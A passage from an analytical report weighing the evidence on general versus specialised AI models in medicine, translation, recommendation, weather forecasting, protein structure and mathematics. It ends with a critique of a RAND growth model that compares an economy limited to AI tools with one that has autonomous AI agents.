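| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B | definite answers | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B | open-ended | 0.516 | 0.568 |

Google built both MedGemma models from its own open general models, and both scored higher than their base models on most of the tests. Baichuan-M3, a much larger Chinese model, beat its base model only on open-ended questions, but it was also cheaper to run.

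Better training methods could explain the difference from the earlier results, but so could the marking. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models were more likely to ignore instructions about how to present an answer, so they wrote a marking program that accepts a correct answer in several forms. Jeong and colleagues marked more strictly. Warner and colleagues also used one prompt per test instead of tuning the prompt for each model, which could have favoured either the medical or the general models.

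General frontier models still led both rankings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate (0.663) on the tests with definite answers, and general models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic took the next four places. On the open-ended tests, GPT-5.2 (0.639) and GPT-5.1 (0.624) led and Baichuan-M3 came third, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview came only eighth, just behind Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters.

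MedGemma 27B gained 0.041 from its medical training and was still 0.161 behind Gemini 3 Pro Preview. As in programming and finance, the base model seems to matter more than the specialised training. Warner and colleagues expect medical training to improve the best general models too. That seems likely, but MedGemma and Baichuan-M3 both started from weaker models.

### The New York University study

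Doctors mostly choose between a chatbot such as ChatGPT and a finished medical product, not between a base model and a medical model derived from it. The medical product may have its own search system and access to journals. The best-known one in the United States is OpenEvidence, a standalone assistant that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. UpToDate, a long-established reference work, offers a competing assistant, UpToDate Expert AI.

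In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at the NYU Langone medical centre published a comparison of these two products with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on all three tests. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes the study and the dispute that followed.

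Two of the tests were existing benchmarks, from which the researchers used 500 questions. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. OpenAI's HealthBench uses conversations about health and marks each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three AI models assessed the answers. For the third test, the researchers collected 100 questions based on real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a group of twelve marked each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

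OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. Its main scientific objection was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions and answers. The model can then answer correctly from memorized text without being able to reason about a similar patient. MedQA has been public since 2020, so the general models could easily have been trained on it. The study's peer reviewers had raised the problem before publication.

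The company also objected that HealthBench's criteria often reward arbitrary points of style. In its example, an OpenEvidence answer scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski found a related but broader complaint in the published peer reviews, which was that the people who design the benchmarks, set the marking standards and train the models often come from the same institutions and use the same methods. A general model might therefore do well partly because its makers share the examiners' idea of a good answer.

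UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody else could reproduce the results, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for what counted as correct. The researchers had published the marking scheme and some sample questions from the third test, but not the full set.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests as the university and the journal required, and declined to comment further.

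The contamination argument is a good reason to discount the MedQA result, but OpenEvidence has not applied it consistently. In 2025 the company announced that its AI had got a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, three months after attacking the study for using MedQA, it promoted its new model, Darwin, as the first to get every MedQA question right. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, the company called MedQA a "fully-independent" benchmark.

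Contamination is also unlikely to explain the results of the third test, which the researchers added after the reviewers' criticism, because a model can't have memorised the answers to unpublished questions. Two outside experts interviewed by Spichak, Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, found this part of the study the most convincing. But Ghassemi added that an overall rating would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational, and that it was no surprise if clinicians had liked using them.

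### OpenEvidence's users and their questions

A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), soon reached the opposite conclusion. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that American physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. The questions covered 30 specialties and included which blood tests a patient needs every year after weight-loss surgery and what size separates a lung nodule from a mass.

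For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty compared unlabeled, identically formatted answers from two of the four systems. On each of five qualities, the physician chose the better answer or rated the two about equal. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

Feng and colleagues summarised the results as win differences:

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

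For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 percentage points. They saw no difference in the other 40%. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three, in percentage points, among physicians who saw the answers without citations.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
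| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence therefore led by 25 to 39 points, but many of its wins were slight, and the lead doesn't show how much more often it was right. If only answers that a physician called "much better" count as wins, its lead in accuracy falls to 9.6 points. The physicians took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which is hardly enough time to read two answers and look up the evidence for them, so the accuracy scores measure what specialists found believable. Specialists who rated the same pair of answers also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement,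 their agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to physicians and paid those who took part. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed their statistical methods in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can check the calculations.

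The company sent the survey to 12,000 physicians, starting four days after the New York study appeared, and only 1.2% completed it. People who admire OpenEvidence might have been more likely to reply. About half of the participants had an account with the company, and they favoured its answers on accuracy by 33.8 points. Those without an account favoured them by 22.6 points, so customer loyalty can't explain the whole result.

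### How the two studies could disagree

| | New York University study | Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the real questions | an enterprise version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians who marked them | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Specialists matched to questions | apparently not | yes |
| Marking | each answer separately, on a four-point scale | two answers side by side |
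| Existing benchmarks | MedQA and HealthBench, marked by AI | HealthBench, marked by physicians |
| Best performers | general models | OpenEvidence |

The most important difference between the two studies may be where their questions came from. Physicians who have both kinds of tool use them for different things. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up simple facts, such as a drug dose, in OpenEvidence, but takes a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion. If others do the same, questions typed into ChatGPT will tend to suit general models, and questions typed into OpenEvidence will tend to suit OpenEvidence. Both studies could then be right about the questions they used.

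Feng and colleagues also excluded follow-up questions and requests for translation, summaries or documents. These exclusions make sense in a study of medical reference tools, but they remove much of the work for which a doctor might want a general assistant. OpenEvidence's lead therefore applies only to answering single medical questions.

The choice of questions can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because both used HealthBench. When physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence again led on all five qualities, though its accuracy lead shrank to 14.1 points. In the New York study, the general models beat it on HealthBench. The general models that lost to OpenEvidence were mostly newer than those that beat it, so improvements in general models can't explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved, or the method of marking may have changed the result.

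There are good reasons to suspect the marking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight general models answer the 620 OpenEvidence questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. If a model ranked its own answer third and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias was two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, even those whose answers the others ranked near the bottom.

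An AI panel that includes one of the competing general models could therefore be biased against a product like OpenEvidence, which isn't on the panel. The same bias might have helped GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 on the open-ended tests in *Medmarks*, where a smaller OpenAI model was one of the judges for most tests. But biased judges don't always change the winner. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. So AI marking alone probably didn't decide the New York result, especially since the general models also won that study's third test, which physicians marked.

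Physicians also tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its win difference in accuracy rose from −23.2 to +2.1. Length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor results, but not OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

Feng and colleagues also gave the general models the plain question and web search, with little guidance on how to answer, while OpenEvidence had presumably spent years adapting its system to such questions. This resembles the unfair comparison that Jeong and colleagues warned about, in which only the medical side has a well-tuned prompt. The test still fairly shows what a doctor gets by typing a question into each product, but a hospital that wrote better instructions for a general model might well close part of the gap.

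OpenAI has made similar complaints about tests of its own products. Kucharski describes a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the seriousness of 52% of emergencies. The researchers had made it pick a multiple-choice answer after a single message. When OpenAI repeated the test and let the model reply freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the cases that had looked dangerous.

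An independent test from July 2026 gives some support to the specialised tools. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network tested several systems on 1,100 real clinical cases in a benchmark called NOHARM. They used about 13,000 physician notes to score potential harm to patients. Ask, an assistant from the physicians' networking company Doximity, came first, ahead of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Doximity has physicians check Ask's output against its sources, so the result may partly reflect their work rather than the model's specialisation.

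These studies suggest that general models don't always beat medical products. For looking up evidence, a good medical product seems to be at least competitive with a frontier model. The evidence for this is weaker in difficult cases that need a long discussion, and in the New York study the general models did better even on physicians' everyday questions.

### Language models inside the medical tools

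The medical tools are built on language models, so their success is weak evidence of what would survive a ban on general models. In a January 2026 funding announcement, OpenEvidence described its product as a group of its own medical models, each for a different specialty, with a central model that sends each question to the right one. The company also has direct access to the contents of leading medical journals, which may explain some of its lead, since the lead was largest for quality of sources. A general model with access to the same journals might do equally well. In investment research, some general models improved greatly when given finance tools.

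If the law allowed adapted models or general models confined to medicine, doctors could keep most of the benefit of looking things up this way, and might not notice a difference. As with investment research, the law would have to count a wide field as a single purpose. Doximity's assistant, for example, summarises patients' notes and drafts documents as well as looking things up.

If training general models were banned, the best substitute might be a language model trained only on medical text. Such a model is more likely to be useful in medicine than in most fields because the medical literature is so large, and Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models of this kind beat general models adapted to medicine. But those models were far weaker than today's products, and nobody has shown that a model trained this way could match OpenEvidence. If it couldn't, doctors would go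 back to searching journals and reference works such as the original UpToDate.

### Patients and working time

Neither study measured whether patients got better or whether doctors saved time. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to say any of these systems improves patients' health. Rodman thinks that standard is too high for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, since nobody expects a reference work to measurably affect patients by itself.

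More accurate answers may also help less than expected, because doctors have to decide which ones to follow. Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 visits to Kenyan primary-care clinics that used an AI assistant. The assistant's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. Yet clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than helpful ones. A small difference in accuracy between a general and a medical model could easily matter less than how clinicians use either one.

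The economic value is just as uncertain, though doctors clearly find these tools useful. More than 80% of American physicians use AI at work, according to Spichak. OpenEvidence's co-founder Daniel Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that American clinicians were sending it over 40 million questions a month in August 2026. If each answer saved one minute compared with the next best source, clinicians would save about 670,000 hours a month. But on simple lookups, a general model might save only as much time as OpenEvidence, or less.

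## Translation, recommendation, weather and proteins: value from narrow systems

Most specialised products in programming, finance and medicine contain a general language model, but some valuable AI systems never needed one. The translation programs of the 2010s, the software that chooses films and advertisements, hurricane models and AlphaFold were each trained to do one job, mostly on data about that job. They are the best evidence that AI can be worth a lot without being general, although the value of such narrow systems is easy to exaggerate.

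### Better translation on eBay

In 2014 the online marketplace eBay replaced the translation software that its Latin American customers used. These customers had no local eBay sites, so they shopped on the American one. When someone searched in Spanish, the software translated the search into English, found matching listings and showed their titles in Spanish. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) used the software change to measure how better translation affects trade.

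eBay had been using Microsoft's Bing Translator. Its new program had learned to translate phrases from eBay's own data and text from the web, with a few hand-written rules for things like brand names and numbers. Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while the new program gave "women's clothing". Language experts accepted 91.4% of the new program's translations of the 500 most common searches, compared with 84.4% of Bing's. The study therefore compares two narrow systems, one of them moderately better, and says nothing about the larger gain from having any translation at all.

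Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as in the customer-support study. They compared the change in American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the change in exports to other countries. Exports to the two groups had moved together in the year before, so the comparison seems fair.

The comparison could still mislead if American sellers had limited stock and shipped goods to Mexico that would otherwise have gone to China. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, with all American exports to the same Latin American countries, on eBay or not, and found similar results. eBay accounts for only 1.38% of American exports in the categories it sells, too little to distort that total.

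The working paper put the increase in exports at 17.5% to 20.9%, depending on the period. The 2019 published version put it at 10.9%, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. The large drop between versions makes the exact percentage uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that exports rose. The effect was also strongest for listings with long titles, products that differ a lot from one another and inexperienced buyers, which is where bad translation should matter most.

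The 10.9% applies to trade on eBay, and some buyers may have switched from other shops. It was also unusually easy for eBay to profit from better translation, since nobody had to change how they bought or sold. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that most uses of machine learning need much more complicated changes before they bring benefits, and warned against generalising from the eBay case.

### Films and advertisements

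Netflix's recommendation system selects the titles each subscriber sees on the home page. About 80% of viewing comes from these recommendations (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). Subscribers watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, but the system can't be credited with 80% of those hours, because people would still find something to watch without it.

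In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated how much less Netflix subscribers would watch if the company replaced its recommendation system with a simpler one. They built a statistical model of how two million American subscribers chose each day among about 7,000 titles, then used it to simulate the change.

| Replacement for the current system | Fall in engagement |
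| --- | --- |
| The method Netflix used ten years earlier | 4% |
| The most popular titles for everybody | 12% |
| Random titles | 16% |

The older method, matrix factorisation, looks for patterns of taste in a large table of who watched what. Personal recommendations add 12 percentage points compared with a list of popular titles, and matrix factorisation achieves eight of those points, so a fairly simple narrow system already provided two thirds of the benefit.

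These are simulations, and they could be wrong if the model misjudges what people would have watched instead. Zielnicki and colleagues checked this with an experiment that randomly changed how often subscribers saw different categories of title. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated well (0.86) with what they did switch to. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, which benefits when people watch more. They make no claim about how much subscribers benefit, and watching more isn't always good for subscribers.

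Aridor and colleagues have firmer evidence on the smaller question of how much recent updates to the recommendation system matter. In an experiment with 8.6 million subscribers, a control group kept the system as it was in February 2025 while everyone else received the usual updates. Over 60 days, the updates increased hours watched by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched by 0.21%. The 0.21% increase is tiny, but it is about a twentieth of the 4% that Netflix gained from ten years of progress. Netflix staff estimated in 2015 that the earlier step, from popularity lists to matrix factorisation, was worth more than $1 billion, and Aridor and colleagues consider the progress since then comparable in value.

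Advertising involves far more money. Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertisements in the second quarter of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. Its total revenue reached $64.6 billion in the third quarter, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. AI helps choose which advertisement each person sees, so it affects nearly all of this revenue. But Meta would still sell plenty of advertising with cruder software.

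Revenue growth doesn't measure the software's value either. Meta showed 14% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, which together account for the whole increase. Better prediction may have contributed to both by keeping people in the apps longer and making each advertisement more likely to lead to a sale. New users, a growing economy or more advertisements per page may also have contributed.

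Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, the company said that its advertising model GEM had increased conversions, such as purchases that follow an advertisement, by 18.9%. Rijo (2026) asks how much of this advertisers can check. Meta has an interest in reporting large numbers, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the Netflix experiment.

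If prediction software accounted for only 5% of Meta's advertising revenue, that would be about $3 billion a quarter. Society would gain less than that, because a shop that makes an extra sale through advertising often takes it from another shop.

### Hurricane forecasts

Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Google DeepMind instead trained its hurricane model on past weather. Hurricane forecasts are usually scored by track error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre.

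In 2026, up to September 6, the model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports these results, which were calculated by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. The model beat the center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as well as the center did, but a method that combines several models and corrects their usual errors predicted strength best.

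These are some of the firmest numbers for any AI system, because a storm's actual path is recorded and someone outside Google did the scoring. Still, the 30% only approximates the difference the model makes. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center has used the model in its own forecasts since 2025, so the official forecasts would probably have been worse without it. But the center also deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the model's forecasts had smaller errors than the center's but at first changed far more, which makes it harder for people to decide whether to evacuate.

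In early October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, but it illustrates how a better track forecast can help people in both places. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model can give an extra day of warning. The number of lives or dollars saved depends on how people use that day, which none of these results measure.

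Narrow systems can still forecast badly. The European weather centre's AI model was worse at predicting hurricane strength than simply assuming an average storm, according to Lowry. In August, its developers introduced a correction that cut the errors to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

### AlphaFold and research on proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain, often about as accurately as an experiment. In July 2021 scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of these predictions, and the public database now covers more than 200 million proteins.

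AlphaFold's value is better measured by what scientists did differently once they had its predictions than by what the equivalent experiments would have cost. Multiplying its 200 million predicted structures by $100,000 per experiment gives $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid for most of those experiments.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied about 547,000 well-documented proteins. Experiments had already determined the shapes of only 8% of them, so AlphaFold added little information about those and a great deal about the rest. Hill and Stein compared changes in the number of papers about each group, which had followed similar trends before AlphaFold's release. Between the release and 2024, basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35% to 40%. Papers on the newly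 predicted proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes AlphaFold a more likely cause of the increase than some unrelated event in 2021.

Because the comparison is relative, it can't show whether total research increased or scientists moved from familiar proteins to neglected ones. Either change could be valuable, since research had clustered on a small number of proteins, but neither has an obvious price. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a separate analysis of 248,191 papers, also found growing interest in genes that lacked experimental structures.

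After AlphaFold's release, laboratories published about as many new experimental structures as before, but they often used a prediction as the starting point for interpreting their data. Hill and Stein add that continuing to do this many experiments may not be efficient, because tenured experts may prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports a more favorable figure, that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. This comes from an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which DeepMind supported but which kept control of the methods and the report. The figure is an association, and the most productive laboratories were also the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, so part of the 40% probably reflects how productive those laboratories already were.

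Forecasts of AlphaFold's value often depend on future drugs, for which there is no comparable evidence yet. Hill and Stein looked at an early step in drug discovery, testing whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no increase in these tests on proteins with newly predicted structures during the first three years. The estimate is noisy and leaves out tests that drug companies keep private. It may also be too soon to see an increase, because scientists have to learn what a protein does in the body before anyone will try to make a drug for it. Clinical trials would take years after that.

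### The missing total

The studies can't be added up to find what all such systems are worth together, because they measure things as different as exports, television viewing, nautical miles and scientific papers.

In 2023, the consultancy McKinsey projected that generative AI could eventually add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and that other AI and data analysis could add $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion. About four fifths of the value would therefore come from outside generative AI, though much of that share would come from ordinary statistics that few people would call AI. These were estimates of what companies might gain if they adopted the technology widely, not gains already made.

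The projection is also out of date as a guide to narrow systems. General models have since become capable agents in programming and research, so its figure for generative AI may well be too low, and the two categories have begun to merge. Meta's newest advertising system, the Generative Recommender, uses a large language model to choose advertisements, and MediaPost reports that the company's finance chief, Susan Li, called it "a paradigm shift". It is reasonable to believe that older kinds of AI still produce a great deal of value, perhaps more than chatbots do, but nobody seems to have measured it. Even if someone did, the total would include systems nobody wants to ban, so it would be of little use for estimating what generality is worth.

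### Where general models have taken over

Translation used to be a standard example of a narrow task, and general models are now among the best at it. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the top systems for most of the language pairs tested, though Anthropic had not built it for translation. Unbabel's specialised model also did very well, but the company had made it from an open general model.

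The older programs are still useful. Experts had already accepted 90% of the Spanish titles from eBay's 2014 system, so a perfect translator could have improved only one title in ten. Improving those titles might still be valuable, because the earlier rise in acceptance from 82% to 90% coincided with a 10.9% rise in trade. The older programs would fall further short on contracts, novels or jokes, where a sentence depends on what came pages earlier.

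Mathematics changed even faster. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, finishing one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took days. A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores while working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. General models have since produced original research. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with solutions to previously unsolved problems.

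AlphaProof depended partly on general models even in 2024, because DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate a large collection of practice problems into Lean for it. A ban on training general models might therefore have slowed AlphaProof too. Lean is the only part of this work certain to survive such a ban, because it checks each step of a proof by fixed rules and doesn't need AI.

### What the remaining narrow fields have in common

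The Innovation Growth Lab describes AlphaFold as narrow AI suited to problems that hold back a whole field, have a huge number of possible solutions and come with enough training data. Solving a problem that holds back a field is valuable, but that doesn't explain why a narrow system should be the one to solve it. The form of the data and of the answer seems to matter more there.

| Field | Main data | Output | Measure of success | Leading systems in 2026 |
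| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricanes | weather records | a path and a strength | distance from the actual path | narrow |
| Protein shapes | sequences and known structures | positions of atoms | agreement with experiments | narrow |
| Films and advertisements | viewing, clicks and purchases | a ranked list | what people watch or buy | narrow, increasingly with language models inside |
| Translation | translated texts | free text | human judgement | general |
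| Mathematics | a few formal proofs and a lot of ordinary text | a proof | whether each step is valid | general |

In recommendation, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, developers have large amounts of structured data, the output always takes the same form, and success is easy to score. They can therefore train a system directly on the score they care about. Translation also has plenty of data, but a sentence can have many good translations and no simple formula picks the best. Mathematics has the clearest measure of success, but it lacked data in the right form. Mathematicians have written most of what they know in ordinary language, which a general model can learn from but a program trained only on formal proofs can't.

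So an objective score isn't enough to keep a narrow system ahead. It also seems to matter whether knowledge from other fields would help. Training on internet text teaches a model a lot about what sentences mean and common ways to prove a theorem, but very little about tomorrow's air pressure over the Gulf of Mexico. Small models for labelling financial text are a partial exception, since they kept their lead for years even though they work with language. Perhaps wider knowledge adds little when a model only has to choose from a short list of fixed labels. Five fields and one exception are too few to establish a rule, and general models may yet improve at forecasting weather or predicting how proteins fold.

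The lead of narrow systems looks least secure in recommendation. A system that learns only from viewing records has trouble with titles that few people have watched. In the Netflix experiment, the updates shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles but hardly helped the most obscure ones. A language model can also use a description of the film, so it might help where viewing data are scarce.

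AlphaFold, weather models, and the older translation and recommendation software would be legal under any version of a narrow-systems regime. Meta could probably keep its new recommender under a law that allowed general models inside single-job products. Under a ban on training general models, it would eventually have to go back to software that learns only from users' behaviour. Meta would then lose the improvement between two generations of recommender, and at Netflix ten years of such progress accounted for about 4% of engagement.

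## RAND's model of an economy limited to AI tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report by Sytsma, attempts to show how limits on AI would affect the growth of a whole economy, which studies of single products can't do. It compares two hypothetical futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people with their work, while in "Agent World", AI systems work without supervision, can replace any worker and can multiply.

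Sytsma describes the tools as narrow systems and the agents as a step towards artificial general intelligence. The gap between the two worlds mostly reflects factors other than generality, so it is a poor estimate of what generality is worth.

### The equations

Both worlds start from a standard formula for a country's output:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ω × N))^(1 − α)

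Y is GDP, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. α (alpha), which Sytsma sets at 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital rather than labour. Agent World adds N, the number of AI agents, and ω (omega), the number of human workers that one agent is worth. If there are as many agents as human workers and each agent is worth one worker, the workforce doubles and output rises by 57% before firms add any capital.

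Technology improves only through research:

growth rate of A = λ × R / A^φ

R is the amount of research effort, and λ (lambda) is a constant that makes the model match actual productivity growth in 2025. φ (phi), about 0.45, makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. Once A has doubled, it takes 37% more research to keep technology growing at the same rate. (Sytsma prints the equation in a slightly different form, but this one fits the report's explanation of φ.)

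In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1 + ψ, where ψ is the extra output each researcher gets from AI tools. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of agent researchers, with each agent counting as one or more people.

In the model, the number of agents depends on how much computing hardware firms buy and how many agents each unit can run. Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year. After a "takeoff" year, falling prices also increase the number of agents per unit, a simplified way to represent agents helping to create more agents.

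Sytsma grades the parameters by the strength of the evidence for them. Those for ordinary capital and population are well established, but most of those for AI are not:

| Sytsma's grade | Parameter | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly grounded | extra output of a researcher with AI tools (ψ) | 10% to 90% |
| Weakly grounded | share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Highly speculative | human workers that one agent is worth (ω) | 1 to 10 |
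| Highly speculative | human researchers that one agent is worth | 1 to 20 |
| Highly speculative | agents per unit of hardware | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Pure speculation | takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Pure speculation | how strongly cheaper hardware multiplies agents | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Pure speculation | change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The number of agents per unit of hardware explains more of the gap between the two worlds than any other parameter, and its highest value is a thousand times its lowest. Developments since the report make the low end look too pessimistic. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year and that the computing capacity under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers. However, each agent would not necessarily be as economically valuable as a worker.

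### The average and the typical run

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of parameters.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. The gap in a typical run is much smaller. Compounding the median growth rates over 20 years gives

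(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65

Even the mean growth rates give a gap of only about 2.1 times. The average gap is larger because growth compounds, so a few very fast runs raise the average a lot. Suppose Tool World always grows by 2% a year, while Agent World grows by 4.6% in nine runs and 16.6% in a tenth. Mean growth in Agent World is then 5.8%, as in Sytsma's results. The gap is 1.65 times in each of the first nine runs and 14.5 times in the tenth, so the average is 2.9, far from the gap in any single run. Some of Sytsma's runs have gaps of several orders of magnitude. One run with a gap of 1,000 times would add about 1 to the average.

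An economy 65% larger would still be a very large gain, but it is far below the figure of 3.55 times, which comes from the runs that Sytsma advises readers to treat with caution.

### Everyday work is missing from Tool World

AI makes Tool World's economy only 3% larger after 20 years because tools can raise output only through A, which grows only through research. The time that AI saves for support workers, office staff and most programmers therefore adds nothing to output in the model.

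If tools also made ordinary workers 10% more productive and firms added capital in proportion, Tool World's economy would be about 13% larger than one without AI. If Agent World got no such benefit, the typical gap between them would shrink from 1.65 times to 1.5 times. Even a 3% gain across the whole economy, similar to the time saved in the Microsoft Copilot trial, would roughly double what AI contributes to Tool World. Leaving out these gains makes tools look much less valuable than they are, but including them would close only part of the gap.

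The missing part may be the larger one. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 (0.4 percentage points out of 1.9 a year). About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by automating ordinary work.

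The benefits of research are hard to measure because they spread to other firms, so 20% could be too low. But research would have to matter several times more than that for leaving out everyone else's work to be a minor simplification.

Erdil and Barnett's argument gives some support to generality, because ordinary work consists of a huge number of different tasks, and even one occupation can require several kinds of ability. They went through 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. But their argument is about AI that takes over whole jobs, which requires autonomy as well as breadth.

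The economist Daron Acemoglu includes ordinary work in his estimate and still expects only a small productivity gain from AI. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports Acemoglu's current estimate as a gain of about 0.55% over ten years, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks. Those figures imply an average saving of about 11% on the affected tasks.

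Sytsma notes that Tool World's extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year is close to Acemoglu's earlier estimate. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because Sytsma's gain comes from faster research and Acemoglu's comes from doing existing tasks more cheaply. If both estimates are right, the total gain is their sum.

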